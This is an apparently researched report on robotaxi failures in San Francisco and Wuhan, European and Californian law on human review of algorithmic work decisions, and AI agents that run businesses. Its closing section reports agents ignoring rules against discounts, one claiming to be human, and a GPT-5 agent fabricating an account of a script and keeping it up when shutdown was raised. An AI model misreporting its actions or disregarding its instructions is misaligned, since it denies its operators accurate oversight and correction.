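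More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, at least 63 by SFCTA's count, somebody had to retrieve the car. The 96 percent is only partly reassuring, because it would include a car that blocked an ambulance for half an hour and then drove off. The data don't show where the cars stopped or how long they stayed beyond two minutes. At two minutes each, the 1,593 stops add up to at least 53 hours.

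The count could also exaggerate the problem. Waymo points out that it includes cars waiting in ordinary traffic, and that nobody can be sure a car needed help without reviewing each stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all the stops had happened at dark signals, fewer than one crossing in four would have involved a long wait. We can't tell how many of the stops the blackout caused, because Waymo keeps its figures for ordinary days confidential.

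The city's own figures are small but measure the harm more directly. The city identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The city thinks 42 is a serious undercount because its staff were busy with the emergency, though people may also have been more likely than usual to report a stopped robotaxi. The two filings disagree on how often first responders had to move a car. The city's records show at least four incidents, while Waymo knew of two.

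### How requests outran the agents

Waymo's public staffing figures are worldwide averages, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose 720 cars are driving in a blackout area and 30 agents each need a minute per answer. If $B_t$ cars are waiting at minute $t$, and each car drives for $T$ minutes between requests, then once requests exceed what the agents can handle,

$$B_{t+1} = B_t + \frac{N - B_t}{T} - c$$

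Here $N$ is the number of cars and $c$ is the number of answers per minute. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing when $B = N - cT$.

| Minutes of driving between requests | Requests in the first minute | Cars waiting once the queue levels off | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 15 | About 15 | 1 minute |
| 20 | 36 | 120 | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 72 | 420 | 14 minutes |

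In the last row, the queue grows by 42 cars in the first minute and reaches about 270 after ten minutes. The agents work at the same speed throughout. Requests have risen less than fivefold, but the wait is 14 times as long.

For a single car, sending a request is sensible because it takes only a minute and might prevent a collision. But each request also makes every car behind it in the queue wait two seconds longer. With 420 cars behind it, one unnecessary request adds a combined 14 minutes of waiting, which the requesting car's software doesn't account for.

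By the same formula, Waymo could also shorten the queue by running fewer cars, adding agents, or having each car ask less often. To clear the queue in the last row by running fewer cars, Waymo would have to take 420 out of the area. That is hard once the queue has formed, because a car waiting for an answer can't drive home. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars started having trouble, and called the episode an "operational management failure". The timeline mostly supports him, since Waymo waited about 55 minutes after the surge began before suspending service, and the ambulance delay and the blocked street near the fire both began in that time.

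Smith suspects that the queue may also have been badly managed. He has seen robotaxi companies with poor systems for sorting and reassigning requests, which can cause longer delays than a shortage of agents alone. Pictures from that Saturday showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If an agent answers the car at the back of a blocked group first, none of the cars can move. Waymo later told city supervisors that it had set up a kind of triage.

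Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that some experts initially suspected the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connections. Waymo's filing mentions only the surge in requests. A backlog of requests also better explains why nearly every stopped car eventually drove on, though some cars may have lost their connection too.

The month before the blackout, Waymo (2025) publicized an outside audit of its remote assistance programme, but the audit evidently didn't ensure that the programme could cope with a blackout.

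### Crossing without asking

Waymo's main fix is to have its cars request remote assistance less often. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests at traffic lights that have lost power. An alert also warns staff when requests suddenly rise. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the supervisors that in a regionwide outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

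In the example, the mark would move the fleet from the last row of the table towards the first. This is quicker than hiring and training hundreds more agents, and it leaves the existing agents free to deal with the car in front of the ambulance. The 7,000 crossings are also decent evidence that the software can usually handle a dark junction.

But the fix removes a bottleneck by removing a human check that the software used to request. Waymo says it introduced the check out of caution in its early days. Whether the check is still worth having depends on how often agents stopped a car that would otherwise have gone. If they did so once in 500 requests, a blackout with 1,500 requests would now lead to three crossings that an agent would have prevented. If the rate was one in 50,000, the check mostly caused traffic jams. Waymo can presumably work out this rate from its logs, and publishing it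 would justify the fix better than any general statement about safety.

The mark also adds to the controller's state estimate, and it can be wrong. If staff draw the area too small, cars just outside it will keep sending requests. If they leave it in place after the lights come back on, cars will have out-of-date information about every junction in it. A wrong mark affects every car in the region, rather than one car at one junction as an agent's mistake does.

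Waymo could keep more of the check by having an agent confirm once per junction that the lights are out, then sharing the answer with every car that arrives in the next few minutes. A hundred dark junctions would need a hundred confirmations every few minutes, however many cars came through. Each car would still have to judge for itself whether the way is clear.

None of this helps much if the next surge has a different cause. After an earthquake, cars might request help with rubble, crowds and closed bridges, and marking a blackout wouldn't resolve those requests. Koopman fears this scenario. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want to require extra permits for fleets above a certain size. Cummings also wants backup remote operations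 for catastrophic failures.

Fleet size matters because robotaxis that run the same software tend to fail together. Human drivers also handle junctions badly when the traffic lights are out, but in different ways and at different moments. According to The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Blackout Leaves Waymo Vehicles Flummoxed*, Waymo had already recalled cars for illegally passing school buses. A shared fault like that is easy to repair because one update can fix every car. In the blackout, each car did roughly what Waymo had designed it to do, which caused trouble only because hundreds of cars did it at once.

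The outage hurt Waymo, which earned nothing from its stopped cars and had to shut down its service for most of a day. The patient waiting for the ambulance, the passengers on blocked buses and the dispatchers on hold also suffered from it. Waymo saves money whenever a firefighter moves one of its cars, because it needs fewer retrieval crews. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, said responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars, according to Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*. Waymo accepted at the hearing that the city's crews do too much of this work. But as long as that help is free, Waymo has less reason than it should to pay for spare capacity.

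### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police in Wuhan started getting calls at 8:57 pm about Apollo Go cars stopped in the road, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, and that the police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure". The police recorded no injuries. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, a commentary by 数智研究社 (2026), says drivers ran into the back of several of the cars.

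Passengers could open the doors, but some didn't want to step out into heavy traffic and called the police instead. Local media reported that some were stuck for nearly two hours. One passenger pressed the emergency button several times and was cut off each time, then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Another passenger's screen showed that help would arrive within five minutes. After ten minutes, he pressed the button, and an agent answered in seconds, told him there was a network fault, and let him get out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

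Nobody in FirstEnergy's control room noticed when its alarms failed in 2003, whereas everyone on these roads could see what was wrong. But passengers couldn't restart the cars, and some couldn't reach anybody at Baidu.

### What Baidu hasn't explained

In April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised that the investigation's findings would be public. As of late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). In early September FintecDaily still could find no explanation from Baidu of the fault or what it had repaired.

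The usual theory is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers and stopped as a precaution. 数智研究社 states this as fact but doesn't say how it knows. The customer service agent's remark about a network fault fits the theory, but the agent may also have been guessing. A faulty software update or a crashed server could also have stopped many cars at once. Each cause would need a different fix, such as releasing updates to a few cars first to catch faulty ones, or adding a backup server in case the main one crashes.

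It would also help to know why only some of Baidu's hundreds of cars in Wuhan stopped. Some of the others were presumably parked, but if any kept driving, comparing their software versions, mobile networks and locations with those of the stopped cars should narrow down the cause considerably. Baidu has surely made this comparison, but other robotaxi companies can't learn from it until Baidu publishes the results.

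If the theory is right and the cars stopped because they lost their connection, the safe stop was a poor fallback. A human driver whose phone loses its signal can still pull over at the next exit. Stopping in a lane makes sense if help is a minute away, but a remote agent can't help a disconnected car, so somebody has to drive out to it. Ten crews that each needed 12 minutes per car, including the trip through the traffic jam, would take two hours to clear 100 cars.

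A draft national standard says that when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, the car's own system must respond reasonably without outside help. Drafters finished the version for final approval on 16 June 2026, according to 数智研究社. Much of the standard's effect depends on whether regulators consider stopping in the fast lane of an elevated road a reasonable response.

### The freeze on permits

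Within a month China had stopped issuing new permits for level 4 cars. According to unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), companies couldn't add robotaxis, start new tests or expand to new cities. Three agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to review their programmes. Baidu's service in Wuhan shut down completely, but its rivals Pony AI and WeRide kept running elsewhere. Regulators had also paused permits for several months from late 2024, after residents of Wuhan protested that Apollo Go threatened taxi drivers' jobs.

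The review finished in late June, and some cities started issuing permits again in July. One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. The new permits at first covered only testing, and each city still had to carry out its own safety review, according to Tessier's *Robotaxis en Chine* (2026). By late October the carmaker Xpeng had a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, as China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) reports.

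Apollo Go returned to three districts of Wuhan in early August, mostly on quieter roads away from the centre. In one of them, Caidian, users could place orders but waited a long time without getting a car. On 18 August Baidu added a risk notice to its app. According to FintecDaily, the notice lists network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures as known risks that riders accept when they order a car. Riders can't control any of these, and Baidu still hasn't told them which one, if any, stopped the cars in March.

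A revision of China's road traffic law, which had its first reading on 25 August, would put more of the responsibility on companies. Before going on the road, driverless cars would have to pass a test of whether they follow traffic rules. The manufacturer or importer would answer for traffic violations committed while the automated system was driving, and would have to prove any claim that the system wasn't involved. These rules would help after a car runs a red light, but they would do less about a fleet that stops, unless authorities treat each car stopped in a lane as a violation.

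Meanwhile, Shenzhen's revised rules, in force since 1 July, clear the way for driverless taxis across the whole city, according to Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026).

### Emergency plans and public data in California

California's Public Utilities Commission opened a review of its robotaxi rules in August 2025, four months before the blackout. San Francisco wants the new rules to require companies to write emergency plans, consult local agencies on them, test them in joint exercises, and update them as their fleets grow. The city says companies cooperate best when they are waiting for a permit, which is a good reason to require cooperation. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the rules should address, because it had already identified improvements.

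That position is hard to accept. Waymo's improvements may well prevent a repeat of 20 December, but the rules would also cover other companies and other emergencies. In a city that expects a major earthquake, loss of power to traffic lights is among the most predictable emergencies.

San Francisco also wants companies to disclose the number, length and location of their stops. The commission gets detailed reports on these stops, but the city can't see them because Waymo claims confidentiality. At the supervisors' hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough staff to respond faster. Waymo's complaint that the raw count misleads people is fair, as SFCTA's mistake shows. Publishing the length and location of each stop would clear up most of the confusion.

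The commission's review was still under way at the end of June 2026, when a judge mentioned it at a hearing on a separate complaint against Waymo (California Public Utilities Commission, *Reporters' Transcript*, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles said in December 2025 that it was drafting standards for remote drivers. Gioino noted in May that the US had no federal safety law for driverless cars, only a draft bill in the House. Senator Markey's office says he has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate remote assistance and is working on a bill to restrict it. He also asked seven companies how often people intervene and how long the connection between car and operator takes.

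The exercises San Francisco has asked for wouldn't need to wait for any of this. Waymo could simulate a few hundred requests arriving at once while city dispatchers call the hotline, and both could time how long it takes to move a particular car out of an ambulance's way.

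## European law: the right to a human decision about work set by software

Waymo's main fix after the San Francisco blackout was to have its cars request human help less often. European law, by contrast, entitles workers directed by software to a human decision, or at least a human review, when the software does something that seriously affects them. How much this protects workers depends on whether the person deciding or reviewing can recognise a mistake and is free to reverse it.

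### What data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

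Companies can avoid this rule in two ways. They can involve an employee in the decision, so that it is no longer solely automated, or they can argue that the decision's effect is too small for the rule to apply. That argument suits dispatch software well because one missed trip costs a driver only a few pounds, although thousands of such decisions together determine what the driver earns.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit-scoring firm SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on that score. By the same logic, Article 22 may still apply when a manager makes the final decision but nearly always follows the software's recommendation.

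### The Amsterdam rulings

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases that ride-hailing drivers had brought against Uber and its rival Ola. Worker Info Exchange, the group behind the audit of Uber's pay, supported the drivers.

The first case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, three of them got messages with no specific details, and Uber told all four that its decision was final. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that nobody at Uber had spoken to them in person and that they lost a good deal of income. Uber said a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

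The appeal court disagreed, finding that the human involvement was little more than a symbolic act because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had. This matters beyond Uber because drivers can't see what happens inside a review team, so they would nearly always lose if they had to prove that a review was only symbolic.

In the second case, drivers in the UK wanted to know how Uber's software matches them with riders, sets fares in advance and calculates average ratings. The third case concerned Ola's "fraud probability score", earnings profiles and allocation of trips, according to WageIndicator. The court considered the effects of this routine software significant enough that Uber and Ola owed drivers an explanation of how it uses their data. In March 2021 the lower court had already ordered Ola to explain one fully automated decision, which was the first time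 a Dutch court had recognised such a right, according to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021). The appeal rulings extended the right to the dispatch and pricing decisions that drivers are subject to throughout the day.

The court also ruled that trade secrets do not justify withholding information needed to explain a decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber failed to comply with the April ruling on the closed accounts, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance.

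The rulings gave drivers information but didn't change any rule. A driver who learns that cancellations count against him can dispute the number of cancellations, but he can't make Uber drop the factor or give it less weight.

The Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine, €824.99 million, on Uber in August 2026. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software had suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently closed accounts over low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding against Uber to a "complete absence of human intervention". According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has since stopped the practice and appealed.

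This case was legally easier than the one about the Kraków team because no human took part. A fine of this size gives every platform a strong reason to add a reviewer, but less reason to make sure the reviewer is good.

### Foodinho's shifts and scores

Foodinho is the Italian arm of the Spanish delivery company Glovo, which developed and ran the algorithm that assigned orders to riders. Assignments depended partly on whether a rider had a bicycle or a moped. A separate "excellence" score determined who could book shifts first. The score was higher for riders who accepted orders promptly and delivered many of them, and it included feedback from customers and restaurants.

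Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho €2.6 million in June 2021, in its first decision about riders. The company had to change how it handled riders' data and check that its booking and dispatch algorithms did not discriminate, according to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021). The authority found that Foodinho had not properly explained the system to riders or ensured its scores were accurate. Riders who lost access to work also had no proper way to have a person review the decision.

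A score like this can be unfair even if the software calculates it correctly, and a reviewer who checks only the arithmetic would miss the problem. Customers may give a low rating because the restaurant was slow or because they dislike the rider's accent. The rider then has to book shifts later, gets worse ones and has fewer chances to improve the score.

The Garante opened a second investigation after a rider died in a road accident in Florence in 2022. After his death, Foodinho's system had sent him a standard notice that it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) fined the company another €5 million. Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho Srl* lists the breaches, which again included the part of Article 22 that guarantees human intervention.

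Investigators also found that the app sent data on riders' movements to undisclosed third parties. EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights* reports that they discovered this by analysing the app's network traffic, which the company had probably never done. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) reports that Foodinho had to prevent discriminatory use of customer feedback and comply with Italy's rules on remote monitoring of workers.

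The authority's technical work is impressive and shows how much a public inspector can see that riders can't. But the second decision came more than three years after the first and found some of the same faults, so the first fine evidently wasn't enough to fix them.

In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that one of Deliveroo's dispatch rules was unlawful, as Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) recall in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The rule gave riders worse access to shifts if they had missed earlier ones, even when they had been ill or on strike. Discrimination law suited the problem better than a right to review, because the rule treated a strike and a no-show alike but no individual rider's score was wrong.

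### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024. It makes it easier for gig workers to gain employee status, by presuming that they are employees if the platform controls their work. Its chapter on algorithmic management goes considerably further than the GDPR:

| Subject | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| Banned data | Not process data on workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations, collect data while they are off work, or predict whether they will join a union or strike |
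| Disclosure | Tell workers which decisions the software makes or supports, its main parameters and how much each one matters |
| Regular evaluation | Examine the effects of automated decisions on working conditions and equal treatment at least every two years, with workers' representatives |
| Reserved decisions | Have a human being decide whether to restrict, suspend or close an account |
| Explanation and review | Explain a decision on request, and answer a request for review within two weeks |
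| Safety | Assess the risks of accidents, psychosocial harm and physical strain, and not put undue pressure on workers |

The people who oversee the software must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform can't dismiss or discipline them for doing so. These provisions address what the Amsterdam court found missing at Uber. They also apply to decisions that software only supports, so a platform can't avoid a review by having an employee approve the software's decision without examining it.

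The duties on evaluation and safety may be more valuable than the right to review. Suppose a platform shortens its delivery deadlines year after year, as Meituan and Ele.me did in China. Each penalty for lateness would follow correctly from the rule, so a reviewer would have no error to fix, but an evaluation of the whole system would have to cover the deadlines themselves.

The directive has two large gaps. Its safety duty covers only workers with an employment relationship, so a self-employed courier must first win employee status. The directive as a whole covers only digital labour platforms, which leaves out Amazon's warehouses. The French fine over scanner data there relied on the GDPR. The European Parliament's 2025 resolution called for similar rules for all workers, but the people with the most closely measured jobs in Europe still rely mainly on general privacy and safety law.

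### Who met the deadline

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met some of the directive's requirements, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans.

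Simet and Bacciarelli, who counted three countries the day before the deadline, report that eight hadn't published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. Germany's upper house had asked the government for a bill in September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). The main provisions of the Czech draft should take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026).

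A directive binds governments, so until a country passes its own law, a courier there generally can't enforce the new rights against a private platform and has to rely on the GDPR. The Court of Justice can fine countries that miss the deadline, as it did in 2025 when it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistle-blowers, but such cases take years.

### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

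The law assumes that a person who reviews the software's decision will notice if it is wrong. The evidence for this is mixed.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested the assumption on 27 radiologists in a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*. The radiologists classified 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
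|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These were trained people doing their own job with the evidence in front of them. Experience helped a great deal, but even the best group fell for most of the bad suggestions. A junior reviewer who handles fraud flags all day will probably not do better.

Overriding the machine more often doesn't solve the problem either. In a 2018 paper, the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that used a job test to recommend applicants for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often hired against the test's advice ended up with workers who left sooner. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.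 It tended to help where people alone did better than the AI.

Field evidence from Pennsylvania is more encouraging. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where software gave each call a risk score and a glitch made some of the scores wrong. Call workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override them. They didn't know about the glitch, but they had listened to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had grounds to doubt a score that didn't fit that information.

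The main difference between the two settings is probably that the call workers had information the score left out, while the radiologists looked at the same image as the software, and its suggestion influenced how they read it. A reviewer who sees only a fraud flag and the data that produced it is closer to the radiologists' position, and arguably worse off. Uber's Kraków reviewers had not heard from the drivers, who were the obvious source of anything the software had missed.

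Workers' own reports suggest that many deactivations are mistakes. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, about a third said their accounts had been deactivated at least once. Nearly half of these workers were later cleared, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Someone can evidently find the errors, but only after the worker has lost income. The figure also doesn't count innocent workers who never got a successful review.

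### Blame without control

A reviewer who can't catch errors may do more harm than good. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. That person protects the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers.

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green extended the argument in 2022, after examining 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies require. The policies can then make a bad system look legitimate, since officials can point to the human who approved its decisions. Green would have agencies show that their oversight works before they use the system.

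The Amazon manager who issued a written warning over a worker's toilet breaks used real discretion, but software had counted the minutes and company policy had set the threshold. If the worker complains, the company can answer that a human made the decision.

The reply is that these failures come from badly designed review. Reviewers need the authority to reverse a decision, enough time to examine it, and information that the software didn't use. The directive explicitly requires that authority. It covers time only indirectly, by requiring platforms to employ enough people for effective oversight. It is weakest on information, because it gives workers a right to request a review after losing an account rather than a hearing beforehand.

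Time costs money, though perhaps less than companies fear. Suppose software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud and 100 of them are innocent. Reviewers cost €30 an hour. All the figures here are invented:

| Type of review | Minutes per case | Innocent drivers cleared | Total cost | Cost per driver cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glance at the flag | 2 | 10 | €1,000 | €100 |
| Check the trips and call the driver | 30 | 70 | €15,000 | €214 |

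The thorough review saves 60 more drivers for an extra €14,000, or about €233 each. A full-time driver could lose that much in two or three days without an account. On these numbers the thorough review is clearly worth paying for, but the platform pays for it and the driver gets most of the benefit. A platform that can easily recruit new drivers will choose the glance unless it is required to do more.

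A faulty update could also flag 20,000 drivers in a night and overwhelm the team that handles 1,000, just as requests from stalled cars overwhelmed Waymo's agents. The safer fallback for drivers would be to keep their accounts open until a reviewer is free, unless passengers might be in danger.

Regulators could check whether human reviewers catch the software's mistakes, without relying on the company's description of the review, by adding known mistakes to the queue and counting how many are caught. Airport security does something similar by inserting images of weapons into baggage scans. This test would be more informative than the share of decisions that reviewers overturn, because a low share could mean either accurate software or inattentive staff. The directive doesn't require this test, but national regulators could reasonably ask for it.

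### The harm between the big decisions

Even excellent reviewers would mostly see suspensions, dismissals and disputed payments, but the best European data suggest that much of the harm comes from the software's everyday operation.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries in 2024 and 2025, according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used the survey to examine how particular algorithmic management practices relate to working conditions. Overall, algorithmic management was associated with less autonomy, more stress and less ability to take breaks. The associations were strongest where software directed how people do their tasks and how fast. Workers subject to several practices at once tended to fare worse.

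These survey correlations can't establish that the software caused the stress, because employers may install pace-setting software mainly in jobs that were already hard. The differences between practices are still informative. A right to a human decision on dismissal does not regulate the pace of work in the months before it.

Labour market institutions may affect job quality as much as software does. In a second analysis in *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026) found the negative associations almost entirely in Central and Eastern Europe, while job quality in Western countries was generally unaffected. They credit labour market institutions, presumably including unions and works councils that can bargain over how an employer uses a system. This is plausible, though the two regions also differ in their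 industries and the jobs people do. If this explanation is right, it supports the directive's duty to consult workers' representatives more than it supports individual review. It is also hopeful that three of the four countries that met the deadline are in Central and Eastern Europe, where the problem seems worst.

### California's second attempt

The US has no equivalent of Article 22, and most legislative activity is in the states. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have regulated automated decisions on hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. HR Dive reported that Newsom shared the concern behind the bill but objected to its "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses that use even innocuous tools, and to restrictions he considered too broad.

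The objection has some force. *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, points out that the bill would have required notices about basic scheduling software. A worker who gets 20 notices about harmless programs may well ignore the one about the program that can end their job.

The bill's sponsor, state senator Jerry McNerney, came back in 2026 with SB 947. It bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers, and requires human oversight and verification when such systems assist in those decisions (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026). On 30 September Newsom signed a set of laws that limit the use of AI to fire, override or monitor workers (Johnson, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, 2026). SB 947's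 requirements start on 1 July 2027. They cover public and private employers of any size and apply to statistical software as well as products sold as AI (CDF Labor Law, 2026).

California's SB 947 goes further than EU law in one respect, because it isn't confined to platforms and would cover warehouses. Its duty to verify is also promising, since anyone verifying a claim of misconduct should need more evidence than the software's own output. But if the duty is read loosely, employers could meet it with just a signature.

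Gig workers elsewhere in the US have patchier rights. Dumesnil (2026) points out in *The Case for Regulating App-Based Work* that Washington state gives ride-hailing drivers, but not food couriers, a right to appeal when a company deactivates them. Dumesnil, a policy researcher who worked as a courier for several months, wants every worker to have a timely appeal to a human and to be paid for all the time they are logged in, including while waiting for orders.

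The other main objection from employers, on both sides of the Atlantic, is that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Companies have a legitimate reason not to publish exactly what triggers a fraud flag, because people would learn to stay just below the threshold. JPMorgan's traders did enormous damage by exploiting a public payment formula. But drivers mostly ask for information that wouldn't help them cheat, such as the fact that customer ratings count for a fifth of their score.

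In a 2025 ruling about the credit-checking firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice offered a workable compromise for the harder cases. A company claiming a trade secret must give the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the individual may see. This would let an inspector examine a fraud rule without publishing it. Inspectors would need to understand the software, and the Garante's work on Foodinho suggests that a determined regulator can find people who do.

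## General AI agents that run businesses and direct other agents

A dispatch program chooses from actions that its engineers listed in advance, such as sending a particular driver to a particular rider. Since 2025, some companies have instead given a general AI model a goal in ordinary language and let it decide what to do. Such a model is an orchestrating agent when it plans work and hands parts of it to other agents, machines or people. The best-documented ones run vending machines, a shop and a café. Most come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI models by putting them in charge of small businesses.

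### From a goal in words to a list of jobs

An orchestrating agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads its goal and the latest messages, writes a plan, and carries out each step with a tool, such as email or web search. It can also write instructions for a person or for another agent, often a copy of the same model. When the results come back, it checks them, updates its notes and plans the next steps. It needs the notes because a business produces far more text in a few months than a model can read at once.

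In Andon Labs' shop and café, a lead agent acts as chief executive while sub-agents handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics, according to Fortune (2026). People do the physical work.

Splitting a job among agents can help a lot when the parts are independent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in June 2025 that a lead agent with several helpers did 90 percent better on its internal research test than one agent working alone. Such systems processed about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. But the helpers depend on clear instructions. After a vague request about a shortage of computer chips, one helper studied the car industry's 2021 crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

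| | Dispatch optimizer | Orchestrating agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | A fixed list, such as driver–job pairs | Anything its tools allow, including emails, purchases and hiring |
| Objective | A formula | A sentence |
| Constraints | The solver rejects any plan that breaks one | Written instructions, which the model may ignore unless its tools enforce them |
| Influence over people | Offers, prices and deadlines | The same, plus argument, flattery and lies |

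The difference in constraints probably matters most, because a written rule is just one of the pieces of text that influence a language model's output. Andon Labs' agents gave discounts even when their instructions forbade it. Limits on an agent's tools work better. Anthropic's shop agent had no access to a payment interface, so it had to go through a person to buy anything.

General agents could also direct fleets. They would most likely do so by changing an optimizer's settings, since using a language model to match thousands of drivers every few seconds would be slow and expensive. If a manager asked for shorter waits, such an agent might cause harm by lowering the optimizer's penalty for giving long trips to tired drivers, even though the agent assigns no trips itself.

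### Claude runs a shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend in spring 2025 by letting Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, the office messaging service. Its instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to generate profits and not to let its balance fall below zero.

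The agent lost money. It offered a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers, and they persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes at a loss. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Andon Labs saw the same eagerness to please in agents at other companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines with more than $14,000 in sales. None of the agents that ran them made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. One agent held a Happy Hour in which it sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer ordered $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay with the credit itself. Another customer ordered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. By the agent's own count, it had promised goods worth about $493,000 for $40 of revenue. When somebody questioned this, the agent asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled the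 orders, so most of the loss was never realized.

Asking an agent what it is doing is a poor way to supervise it. When an Andon Labs employee asked a GPT-5 agent how it dealt with Amazon, it described a script that logged in and filled the shopping cart, but no such script existed. When the employee pressed for details, the agent gave a name for the script and a list of its inputs. It never admitted that it had made this up, even when he raised the possibility of shutting it down. An operator therefore needs its own log of what the agent's tools did.

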